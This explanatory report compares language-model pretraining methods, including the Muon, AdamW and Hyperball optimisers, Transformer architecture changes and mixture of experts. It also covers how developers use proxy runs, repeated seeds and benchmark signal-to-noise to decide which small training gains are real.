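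They started from settings like those in each optimiser's original paper. They then tried a range of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. In one AdamW example, doubling the warm-up and halving the batch size cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the settings from a fitted formula. A full search with AdamW found no settings that improved on the predicted ones by more than 0.003.

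Many papers had used an AdamW baseline with a recipe descended from GPT-3 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning the learning rate alone made this baseline up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimiser that was no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training because it was run with a better learning rate.

Optimisers need different settings, so giving them all the same ones doesn't make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (a matrix-based method) and 0.6 for Lion, which saves memory by keeping only one running average. On one 520-million-parameter model, just doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value was enough to erase its lead over a weaker optimiser.

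Wen and colleagues found that no rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. They measured speed as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the rival's final loss, divided by the number the rival used. For a fixed model size, this ratio is a compute multiplier, as long as the rival's updates don't use much more compute than AdamW's. Matrix-based optimisers reached a ratio of about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. Optimisers that treat each parameter separately averaged under 1.2.

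Muon and SOAP's lead over AdamW shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 8, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and a simple variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum matched them. The gain also no longer showed up in benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 per cent over ten tests and Muon 66.98. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1.

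More data increased the lead of the matrix-based methods, whereas more parameters had reduced it. More data also changed their order. Muon was best at Chinchilla ratios of up to 4, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 8. The choice between these methods therefore depends on the ratio a developer plans to use, which for small models is often much higher than 8.

Undertuned baselines continued to appear after the benchmark came out. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed a variant of Muon in which weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) re-tested the variant on very small models. With the same settings for both versions of Muon, the variant appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52, but the factor fell to 1.03 after each version was tuned separately.

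The shared settings had too much weight decay for models of this size. The variant applies about a quarter less decay over the run, so much of its apparent gain probably came from partly correcting this excess. The variant still had a small advantage in all four repeated comparisons at the smallest size. That advantage grew somewhat between 1.9 and 15 million active parameters (those used to process any one token), though the larger sizes had only one run per setting.

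### Why rankings change as the learning rate falls

Wen and colleagues found that comparing optimisers partway through a run to save compute can rank them in the wrong order, because their loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate is falling.

The usual explanation is that training loss has two parts. One part depends on how far the model has moved towards good parameter values. The other comes from jitter, because taking large steps makes the parameters swing back and forth along the steepest directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter, and the loss falls quickly. An optimiser that has made more progress but jitters more can therefore have a higher loss than its rival at the halfway point and a lower loss at the end.

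Some settings also look better early in training than they do at the end. If weight decay is too weak, the weights grow and each update changes their direction less, which works like lowering the learning rate too early. The loss then drops sooner but levels off at a higher value. A fair comparison therefore needs finished runs, each with a learning-rate schedule planned for its own length. A checkpoint taken after 10 billion tokens of a 20-billion-token run is not equivalent to a finished 10-billion-token run.

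### Hyperball

Some of the same researchers then looked for a way to stop Muon's lead from shrinking. Their method, Hyperball, first appeared in December 2025. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that it replaces weight decay and works with Adam, Muon or another optimiser. Weight decay only indirectly controls the size of the weights, and therefore how far each update turns them, whereas Hyperball sets both directly.

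Let R be the initial size of a weight matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At each step, Hyperball rescales the underlying optimiser's proposed update to length η × R, subtracts it from the weights, and then rescales the weights to size R. The matrix therefore moves over the surface of a sphere, and η determines how far it turns. The network can still represent the same functions because the later layers can compensate for a fixed scale.

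On 1.2-billion-parameter models, ordinary Muon was again about 10 per cent faster than AdamW, measured in tokens. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster, and its lead grew as training lengthened from one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. Hyperball tended to start slightly behind and overtake as the learning rate fell, so an early comparison would have given the wrong ranking.

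Wen and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This is weaker evidence than the result at 1.2 billion parameters, because they chose the settings for both runs by hand and an undertuned AdamW could account for some of the gap. The two runs also differed in both the optimiser and the control of the weights.

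Hyperball may also save compute by keeping the best learning rate more stable as layers are added. As the number of layers rose from 4 to 512, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, about 3 with AdamW and about 4 with ordinary Muon. Developers who tune the learning rate on small models and reuse it on large ones would therefore make smaller errors with Hyperball.

### Tokens saved and time saved

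These figures are all in tokens, but developers pay for chips by the hour. An optimiser that needs 20 per cent fewer tokens saves no time if each update takes 25 per cent longer.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues compared the AdamW and Muon optimisers. They trained language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters on a single A100 graphics processor, along with some small image classifiers. For each task, they tried 23 settings per optimiser, then ran each optimiser's best setting five times, pairing AdamW and Muon runs that had the same starting weights. When trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by an average of 4.8 per cent on the smaller language model and 7.0 per cent on the larger.

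With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. AdamW's loss, averaged over the run, was 7.0 per cent lower on the smaller language model and 3.4 per cent lower on the larger one. At the end of the time budget, AdamW's lead on the larger model was only 0.7 per cent, which could be chance. Muon processed text at less than half AdamW's speed. Its updates took 56 to 63 per cent of training time on the language models, compared with about 9 per cent for AdamW.

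The cost of Newton–Schulz depends on the size of the matrices and not on the amount of text in the batch. For a matrix whose shorter side is m, five rounds take at most about 30 × m FLOP per parameter. The rest of the training step takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each of the B tokens in the batch. Muon therefore adds at most:

(30 × m) / (6 × B) = 5 × m / B

In the larger of the two language models, m is 384 and B is only 4,096, so Muon adds up to 47 per cent to the arithmetic for the matrices it handles. The measured slowdown was even greater, though Akhtar and colleagues note that their implementation was basic. A standard 8-billion-parameter model might have m = 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, in which case even 16 rounds would add less than 0.3 per cent to the arithmetic. The language result is therefore a good reason for caution about tests on a single chip, but weak evidence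 about large runs.

In large runs, Muon's work is harder to divide among chips than AdamW's. AdamW treats each parameter separately, so developers can split its work among thousands of chips in any way they like. Muon needs a whole matrix of parameters at once, so the chips either exchange more data or divide the work by layer. Wen and colleagues cite work in which a good implementation keeps the extra time per step under 10 per cent, but an overhead close to that would still cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in tokens.

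Muon's overhead can be serious in models much larger than those trained on the single A100. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At all four sizes, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

### Muon in large production runs

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made the best-known claim for Muon in 2025. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) restates the claim as Muon being about twice as efficient as Adam in compute-optimal pretraining. Wen and colleagues criticise the comparison for giving both optimisers the same shared settings and for relying partly on unfinished runs. The comparison also covered only a Chinchilla ratio of 1.

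Other estimates of the saving are lower. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW, a multiplier of about 1.11 to 1.18. *LoopTitan* (2026) used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. AdamW needed 1.53 times as many tokens as Muon to match Muon's loss after a run of 5 billion tokens. The ratio fell to 1.39 at the loss AdamW reached with 20 billion tokens. This is the opposite of the trend in the eleven-optimiser benchmark, but these were single runs.

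Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon quickly. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and Xin reports that Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek used it for most parts of its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from applying Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer. *On MUON optimization* finds that Muon and its variants are overrepresented among the highest-scoring models whose developers disclose the optimiser.

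Adoption shows that developers with large budgets think Muon is worthwhile, but not how much compute it saves them. A developer might switch just for the lower memory use or the stability. Developers often scale Muon's updates to match the size of AdamW's so they can keep their existing settings. Switching then takes little work, so even a modest gain could justify it.

NVIDIA's study offers the best public evidence at this scale. Khona and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on two models. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The larger has 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 30 times as much compute as the largest run in the eleven-optimiser benchmark. Both optimisers used batches of 25 million tokens on the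 smaller model, but Muon's batches were twice the size of AdamW's on the larger one. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Test score (%) | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
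| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon was level with AdamW or ahead on everything except mathematics in the larger model. It also had a lower training loss with fewer sudden spikes. These results don't fit well with the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but Khona and colleagues didn't search for the best settings for each optimiser. They matched the size of the two optimisers' updates and used the same weight decay for both. They also didn't translate the differences into a compute multiplier.

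Batch size probably explains much of the disagreement. As the NVIDIA team made batches larger, AdamW became less efficient and less stable, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient and stable at batches of up to 100 million tokens. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues used batches of around half a million tokens, where AdamW does not have this problem, and Muon ranked below two variants of AdamW in another benchmark with even smaller batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* also found that Muon's advantage stays constant or grows as batches get larger. For a frontier developer, the main benefit of these optimisers may be that they let it use more chips at once and finish training sooner, which would not show up in a count of tokens at a small batch size.

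The NVIDIA team also ran into a problem that was easy to miss in small tests. The standard version of SOAP recalculates its main directions only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the newest gradient when it does. This caused temporary spikes in the loss on a 621-million-parameter model and made training fail on an 8-billion-parameter model. After the team fixed this, SOAP did slightly better than Muon but used more memory.

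### After fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if it leads to a better finished model, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Ruan and colleagues pretrained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. The models pretrained with Muon adapted better than those pretrained with Adam.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and data budget, but that whether it was also better after fine-tuning depended on the amount of pretraining data. The paper judged fine-tuning by both how much a model learned and how much it forgot. At 60 million parameters, models pretrained with Muon matched or beat those pretrained with AdamW only up to a certain amount of pretraining data. Beyond that point, the AdamW models were better on all four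 fine-tuning datasets. If the same happens in large models, a compute multiplier based on pretraining loss would overstate Muon's value, especially for developers who train far beyond a Chinchilla ratio of 1.

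## How much do architecture changes contribute?

In small tests, most changes to the Transformer's layers since 2017 have each been worth less than a doubling of compute. Mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, is probably worth more in large runs. Patel and Han measured a gain of 3.7 times for model recipes, but that figure covers optimisers and learning-rate schedules as well as some of these changes. Developers adopted several of the changes mainly for benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure, such as keeping a long run stable or fitting long documents into memory.

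### Inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, describes MAI-Base-1, a base model with 78 layers and 6,656 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the later one's query by the earlier one's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the block outputs the weighted average of the values. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

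The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix to make a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The layer adds each block's output to that block's input, so the token's list accumulates the outputs of all the blocks so far.

### What developers changed

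The running total can grow or shrink as it passes through many layers, which makes training unstable. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The 2017 design normalised the total after adding each block's output, so every layer rescaled the contributions of all the earlier ones, and gradients had to pass back through every rescaling. Developers now normalise only the copy that enters each block and do not rescale the total itself. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that every Transformer implementation then in use had adopted this change.

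The original normalisation method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the list and then divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. It divides each entry x by the root mean square of the whole list and multiplies by a learned scale g:

x ← g × x / √(mean of x²)

This takes less work, and Narang and colleagues found that it made training faster and the model slightly better.

Attention on its own ignores word order, because the score depends only on what is in the two lists. The 2017 design marked each position by adding a fixed pattern of sine waves to the token's numbers. Rotary position encoding instead treats the entries of each query and key as pairs, pictures each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, each pair of entries adds this to the score:

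|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n) × θ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per position. Only the distance m − n matters, so the model doesn't have to learn the same relationship separately for the start and the end of a document.

A gated activation makes the feed-forward block more flexible. It computes two lists from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry, so one list scales each entry of the other. The most common version, SwiGLU, needs a third matrix, so developers usually make all three smaller.

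Other changes save memory when the model is in use. A model writes one token at a time and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. MAI-Base-1 has 80 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so it stores a tenth as many numbers as it would if each head had its own set. DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one short list of numbers per token.

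Many recent models also restrict how far back most layers can reach. In MAI-Base-1, five out of every six layers use only the last 512 tokens. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar layouts in two open model families. In OLMo 3, three out of four layers use a sliding window of recent tokens, while in Qwen3.5, three out of four keep a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention.

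### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ablated several of these changes in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates for each version. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
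| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Sine-wave position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU, an ungated activation | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | AdamW | 1.67 |

The three learning-rate schedules they tried differed by less than 5 per cent, and Adam and AdamW were about equal.

These runs used only about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, so the exact figures may not hold for large models. The network had only about four layers, and normalising after each block causes more trouble in deeper networks, so the 1.87 figure may understate the benefit of switching away from it. The position-encoding result comes from passages of just 128 tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues expect it to depend on text length. Other estimates they cite for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7.

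They did not test tokenisers, because a tokeniser changes the units in which researchers measure loss. A model that predicts short pieces of words has an easier task at each step but needs more steps to cover the same text. They take a rough multiplier of 1.68 from earlier work in which an inefficient tokeniser raised training costs by 68 per cent, but consider it too uncertain to include in their main total. That figure compares a good tokeniser with a bad one, so a developer who already has a good one should expect a much smaller gain. Microsoft AI saw some improvement from tokenisers it trained itself, but chose an existing OpenAI tokeniser because it was easier to use with the company's other software.

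### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so adding parameters to store more knowledge also adds compute. A mixture of experts allows more parameters without a proportional increase in compute. It replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. The model then runs only the few experts with the highest scores.

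MAI-Base-1 has 512 experts in every second layer and uses 8 of them for each token. It has 962 billion parameters in total, but only 34.7 billion, or 3.6 per cent, are active for any one token. Its main pretraining phase covered 30 trillion tokens. Since only active parameters do any arithmetic, the compute was roughly:

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with all 962 billion parameters would have needed 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the same text, about 28 times as much. The compute multiplier should be calculated using a smaller dense model that reaches the same loss, rather than this one, which would probably have been better.

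Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model at Ant Group, the Chinese company that develops the Ling models. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on tests, using about a seventh of the compute.

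Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than 2 times, based on several earlier comparisons. The two estimates differ partly because they cover different designs. Gundlach and colleagues study progress up to 2023 and leave out more recent ways of scaling the number of experts. In more than 300 training runs, Tian and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as they added experts without activating more of them, down to an activation ratio of 0.8 per cent. Splitting the experts into smaller ones also helped, up to a point. Each design's multiplier grew with the compute budget, and the sevenfold figure applies at about 10^22 FLOP.

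Comparisons between mixture-of-experts and dense models also depend on the training settings. Each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, so its gradient is noisier than a dense layer's. Tian and colleagues found that, in large runs, mixtures work best with much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models. Reusing the dense model's settings would therefore understate the gain from a mixture.

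A multiplier of 2 is probably too low for the sparse designs that developers now use, but the figure of 7 comes from one developer and one pair of large runs. It also doesn't account for memory, since the mixture-of-experts model had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. Further gains from sparsity look smaller. In Microsoft AI's tests, going from 256 experts to 512 had the same effect as using about 1.19 times the compute, and going from 256 to 1,024 had the same effect as using about 1.35 times. But Microsoft chose 512 to keep the model efficient to train and run.

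### Changes that did not carry over

Researchers have proposed many more architecture changes than the successful ones described so far, usually with experiments in which the new design performed better. In 2021, Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, re-implemented more than 40 of these proposals in a single codebase. They trained models of about 223 million parameters on 34 billion tokens, using the same hyperparameters for almost all of them, and tested the models on tasks such as summarising and answering questions.

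Most of the architecture changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model slower or added parameters. Several of the useful changes, including mixture of experts, had first appeared in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. They suspected that many reported gains depended on details of the original implementation.

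The researchers checked whether the other designs had done worse because of implementation mistakes or unsuitable settings. To look for mistakes, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new version was correct. To test the settings, the researchers tried 25 further configurations of one losing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its original loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard model. Only two of the new configurations improved on the original, and the better one reached about 2.27, still worse than the standard model.

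In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 tests. Six changes scored above the range expected from chance, six scored below it, and seven made no clear difference. After correcting for the number of changes tested, only two of the six improvements remained significant, and the larger raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

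The results were more encouraging at 3 billion parameters, where all seven of the promising changes that finished training beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. One was normalising the queries and keys inside the attention block, which MAI-Base-1 also does. All seven were compared with the same single run of the standard model, so if that run scored unusually low, every gain would look too large. But repeated runs of the smaller standard model varied by only about 0.2 points, so at least some of the gains are probably real.

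A change that fails in a shared codebase may still help elsewhere. Attention residuals, which replace a layer's running total with a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs, were among the worst performers. They lowered the average score by about 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 7 points at 3 billion. Yet *Attention Residuals*, the paper by Moonshot's Kimi team that introduced them, reported gains in a large mixture-of-experts model, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a more recent model that uses them. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each change separately, and they acknowledge that some failures might become gains at larger scales.

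### What a FLOP count misses

Two designs can use the same number of FLOP and take different amounts of time to train. Microsoft compared the layout it chose, which alternates expert layers with dense ones, with a more common layout that has experts in every layer. When the common layout included one expert that processed every token, its compute multiplier relative to Microsoft's was 1.03, but its training-time multiplier was 0.82, so it would have taken about 22 per cent longer to reach the same loss. Chips have to exchange tokens at every expert layer, which takes time but almost no arithmetic, and this probably explains much of the difference.

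Microsoft still uses FLOP for most of its tests because a FLOP count shows how a new design and an established one would compare if both had received the same engineering effort. Engineers have spent years making established designs run fast, so a new design can look slow just because nobody has optimised it yet.

Memory for long documents is also missing from the count. If MAI-Base-1 had separate keys and values for all 80 heads and used the whole text in all 78 layers, it would need to store more than 800 gigabytes for a text of 256,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. Sharing keys and values between heads and limiting most layers to 512 tokens reduces this to about 14 gigabytes. A test on short passages would show almost none of this benefit, and might show slightly higher loss. Long texts also use more compute than the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives. The formula leaves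 out attention scores, and the number of these quadruples when the length of the text doubles.

Training also needs memory, because the software must store intermediate results to calculate the gradients. A simple implementation of attention residuals would store three times as many of these results as usual. The developers of the AliceAI model avoided this by combining the outputs of every four layers and recomputing the attention results when needed. Recomputing adds FLOP, so it looks worse on a FLOP count, but it can save enough memory for the model to fit on the chips.

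Stability matters most in the longest runs, where a failure wastes the most compute. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that remained significant in the smaller Tencent tests, normalises before the attention block but after the feed-forward block. It raised the average score by 0.7 points in the 24-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. In the 28-layer model with 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues tried it from three random starting points, and all three runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. A different learning rate might have prevented this, but a run that breaks down never reaches the target loss, so the change had no compute multiplier at that size. Small tests can also understate a change's value. Normalising before every block was equivalent to 1.87 times the compute in a tiny network, but a very deep network may not finish training without it.

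## How do developers decide which small gains are real?

Developers test a change on small models first because a full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea. A gain in a small model may be luck, or it may be real but disappear in a larger model. Developers therefore repeat runs to check for luck and train models of several sizes to see whether the gain persists. In one large public test, a single small run picked the better of two training datasets about 80 per cent of the time. That is reliable enough to reject bad datasets, but not to detect many of the gains developers look for, which are smaller than the differences between datasets.

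### From small run to main run

A proxy run is a small training run that stands in for a large one. The developer trains one small model with the proposed change and one without it, after tuning the settings of both. If the model with the change does better, the developer ideally repeats the comparison with other random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of a run, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. The developer then tests the changes that still help on larger models, and fits a curve to the results at each size to predict each change's effect in the main run.

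Microsoft AI describes most of these steps in its June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1. The company uses a "scaling ladder" of eight models, from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines almost everything else about a model, such as the length of each token's list of numbers, which has 1,024 entries in the 12-layer model and 6,656 in the 78-layer one. Researchers can therefore try a change at several sizes without redesigning the model each time.

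Microsoft gives all the models in an experiment the same number of tokens per active parameter. Most of its architecture tests use 100 to 200, which it considers close to compute-optimal for its designs, but its main runs use 500 to 1,000. This gap is a possible weakness because the ranking of architectures might change with the amount of data, as the ranking of optimisers did in the eleven-optimiser benchmark.

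Microsoft fits a scaling law to the baseline models and uses it to work out the candidate's compute multiplier at several compute budgets. The researchers look for gains that persist as compute grows, because they have found that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink. An accepted change becomes part of the baseline, so the next candidate has to improve on that. Together, the changes accepted between the second and fifth generations of the model were worth 1.69 times the compute.

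The loss in these tests is a weighted average over nearly 40 private collections of text, such as Microsoft's own code and specially commissioned solutions to mathematics problems. Code has half the total weight, science and mathematics have 17.5 per cent each, general knowledge has 10 per cent and multilingual text has 5 per cent. These weights affect which changes score best. Doubling the number of experts from 256 to 512 improved the loss on code as much as using about 1.20 times the compute would have, but the equivalent figure for multilingual text was only 1.09. A developer that gave multilingual text more weight would therefore have had less reason to make the change.

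Microsoft prefers loss to test scores partly because small formatting differences can change a score. One mathematics test accepts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular typesetting command, and one coding test mixes Windows and Unix line endings. A dataset can therefore raise a score by teaching the model a format. Public test questions have also leaked onto the web, often with their answers. In some of Microsoft's experiments, data meant to improve coding also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, apparently because of such leaks.

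Developers can't make every choice using a ladder based on pretraining loss. Microsoft lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining, instead of the more common hundredth, because the smaller reduction gave better results after reinforcement learning. The benefit appeared only after that stage, which would be too expensive to repeat for every candidate.

The research institute Ai2 uses a similar ladder for its open OLMo models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with published rules for setting the learning rate and batch size at each size. Ai2 released all 1,050 models, including those trained on the worst data, so outsiders can check its conclusions. Microsoft tests much larger models but publishes only a few of its comparisons.

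### Luck and selection

If a developer tests 100 changes that have no effect, some will still beat the baseline by chance. If the chance differences follow a bell curve, about 2.3 of the 100 will win by at least two standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a chance difference. Those winners will look about 2.4 standard deviations better than the baseline on average, but adding them all to the recipe will not improve the model.

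These false gains can look substantial when converted into compute. At 10^17 FLOP on the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a standard deviation of 0.003 in loss would make each false winner appear to save about 3.4 per cent of compute. A developer who tested 440 useless changes would accept about ten of them and expect compute efficiency to rise by a factor of 1.4, but the new model would be no better than the old one.

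Small real gains are hard to pick out from this noise. Suppose that 10 of the 100 changes help, each by one standard deviation, and the other 90 do nothing. On average, about 1.6 of the real improvements will pass the two-deviation test, along with about 2 of the useless changes. More than half of the accepted changes are therefore useless, and the measured gains from the real ones are about 2.5 times their true size.

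Training four models with each candidate and four with the baseline halves the standard deviation of the difference between their averages. If the threshold stays at two standard deviations, about 5 of the 10 real improvements now pass, and the number of useless changes that pass stays at about 2, but the tests use four times as much compute. Repeating only the comparisons that passed, with new seeds, uses less. A useless change has only a 2.3 per cent chance of passing again. The developer should estimate the gain from the new runs alone, because an average that included the original result would also include some of the luck that got the change selected.

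Magnusson and colleagues found that 1-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds could have scores with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on a single test. Averaging scores over many tests reduces this noise. In the Tencent study of architecture changes, repeated runs of the baseline varied by only about 0.2 points on the average of 12 tests.

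Microsoft's training software is deterministic, so two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce exactly the same model. This helps engineers find faults but doesn't remove luck, because repeating a lucky run gives the same lucky result, and changing any part of the recipe has much the same effect as drawing a new seed. Microsoft AI's account of pretraining describes no repeats with other seeds. Its ladder provides some protection because each size is a separate run. If the baseline's curve is accurate, a useless change has only about a 1 in 16 chance of beating it at four sizes out of four.

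### Do small runs pick the right data?

Developers rarely find out whether a small test led them to the right choice, because they don't train a second large model with the rejected option. DataDecide, by Magnusson and colleagues, did train the alternatives. It compared 25 datasets, including well-known web corpora, filtered versions of them and mixtures. At every model size, it trained models on each dataset with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The experiment used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

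For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the researchers then checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked the same way at both sizes, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80 per cent, using roughly 2 per cent of the compute of the larger models.

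Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from models of several small sizes and extrapolating it. For the same compute, none was more accurate than ranking the datasets at a single size. In principle, a curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't. But the benchmark scores were noisy, and the resulting errors in the curves may have cancelled this advantage. The result is weak evidence about Microsoft's ladder, which predicts loss instead of benchmark scores and includes much larger models.

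DataDecide found that, for choosing between datasets, partly trained models were as good a guide as finished models that had used the same compute. In optimiser comparisons, however, unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking. A likely reason for the difference is that all the DataDecide models of a given size had the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so they were at the same stage when compared.

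The 80 per cent figure is an average, and accuracy varied widely between tests. Tiny models could predict the ranking of datasets on ARC-Easy, while even the larger ones were little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Most of the mistakes probably involve pairs of nearly equal datasets, which is the kind of choice a developer faces when looking for a 2 per cent gain.

In *Signal and Noise*, another Ai2 study, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a test reliable. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. A test is therefore more useful when the gaps between models are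 large compared with the fluctuations in a single model's scores.

Measuring noise this way needs only one training run. To check that it was a good substitute for repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. When scores on a test varied a lot across these models, a single model's score on that test also varied a lot late in training. For example, one model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints.

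The most useful improvement was to measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the length of the answer. An ordinary score changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right, whereas bits per byte can improve even if a small model still gets every question wrong. The table shows how well each measure predicted the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models from 150-million-parameter models in tests by Heineman and colleagues.

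| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
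| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Average score over 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

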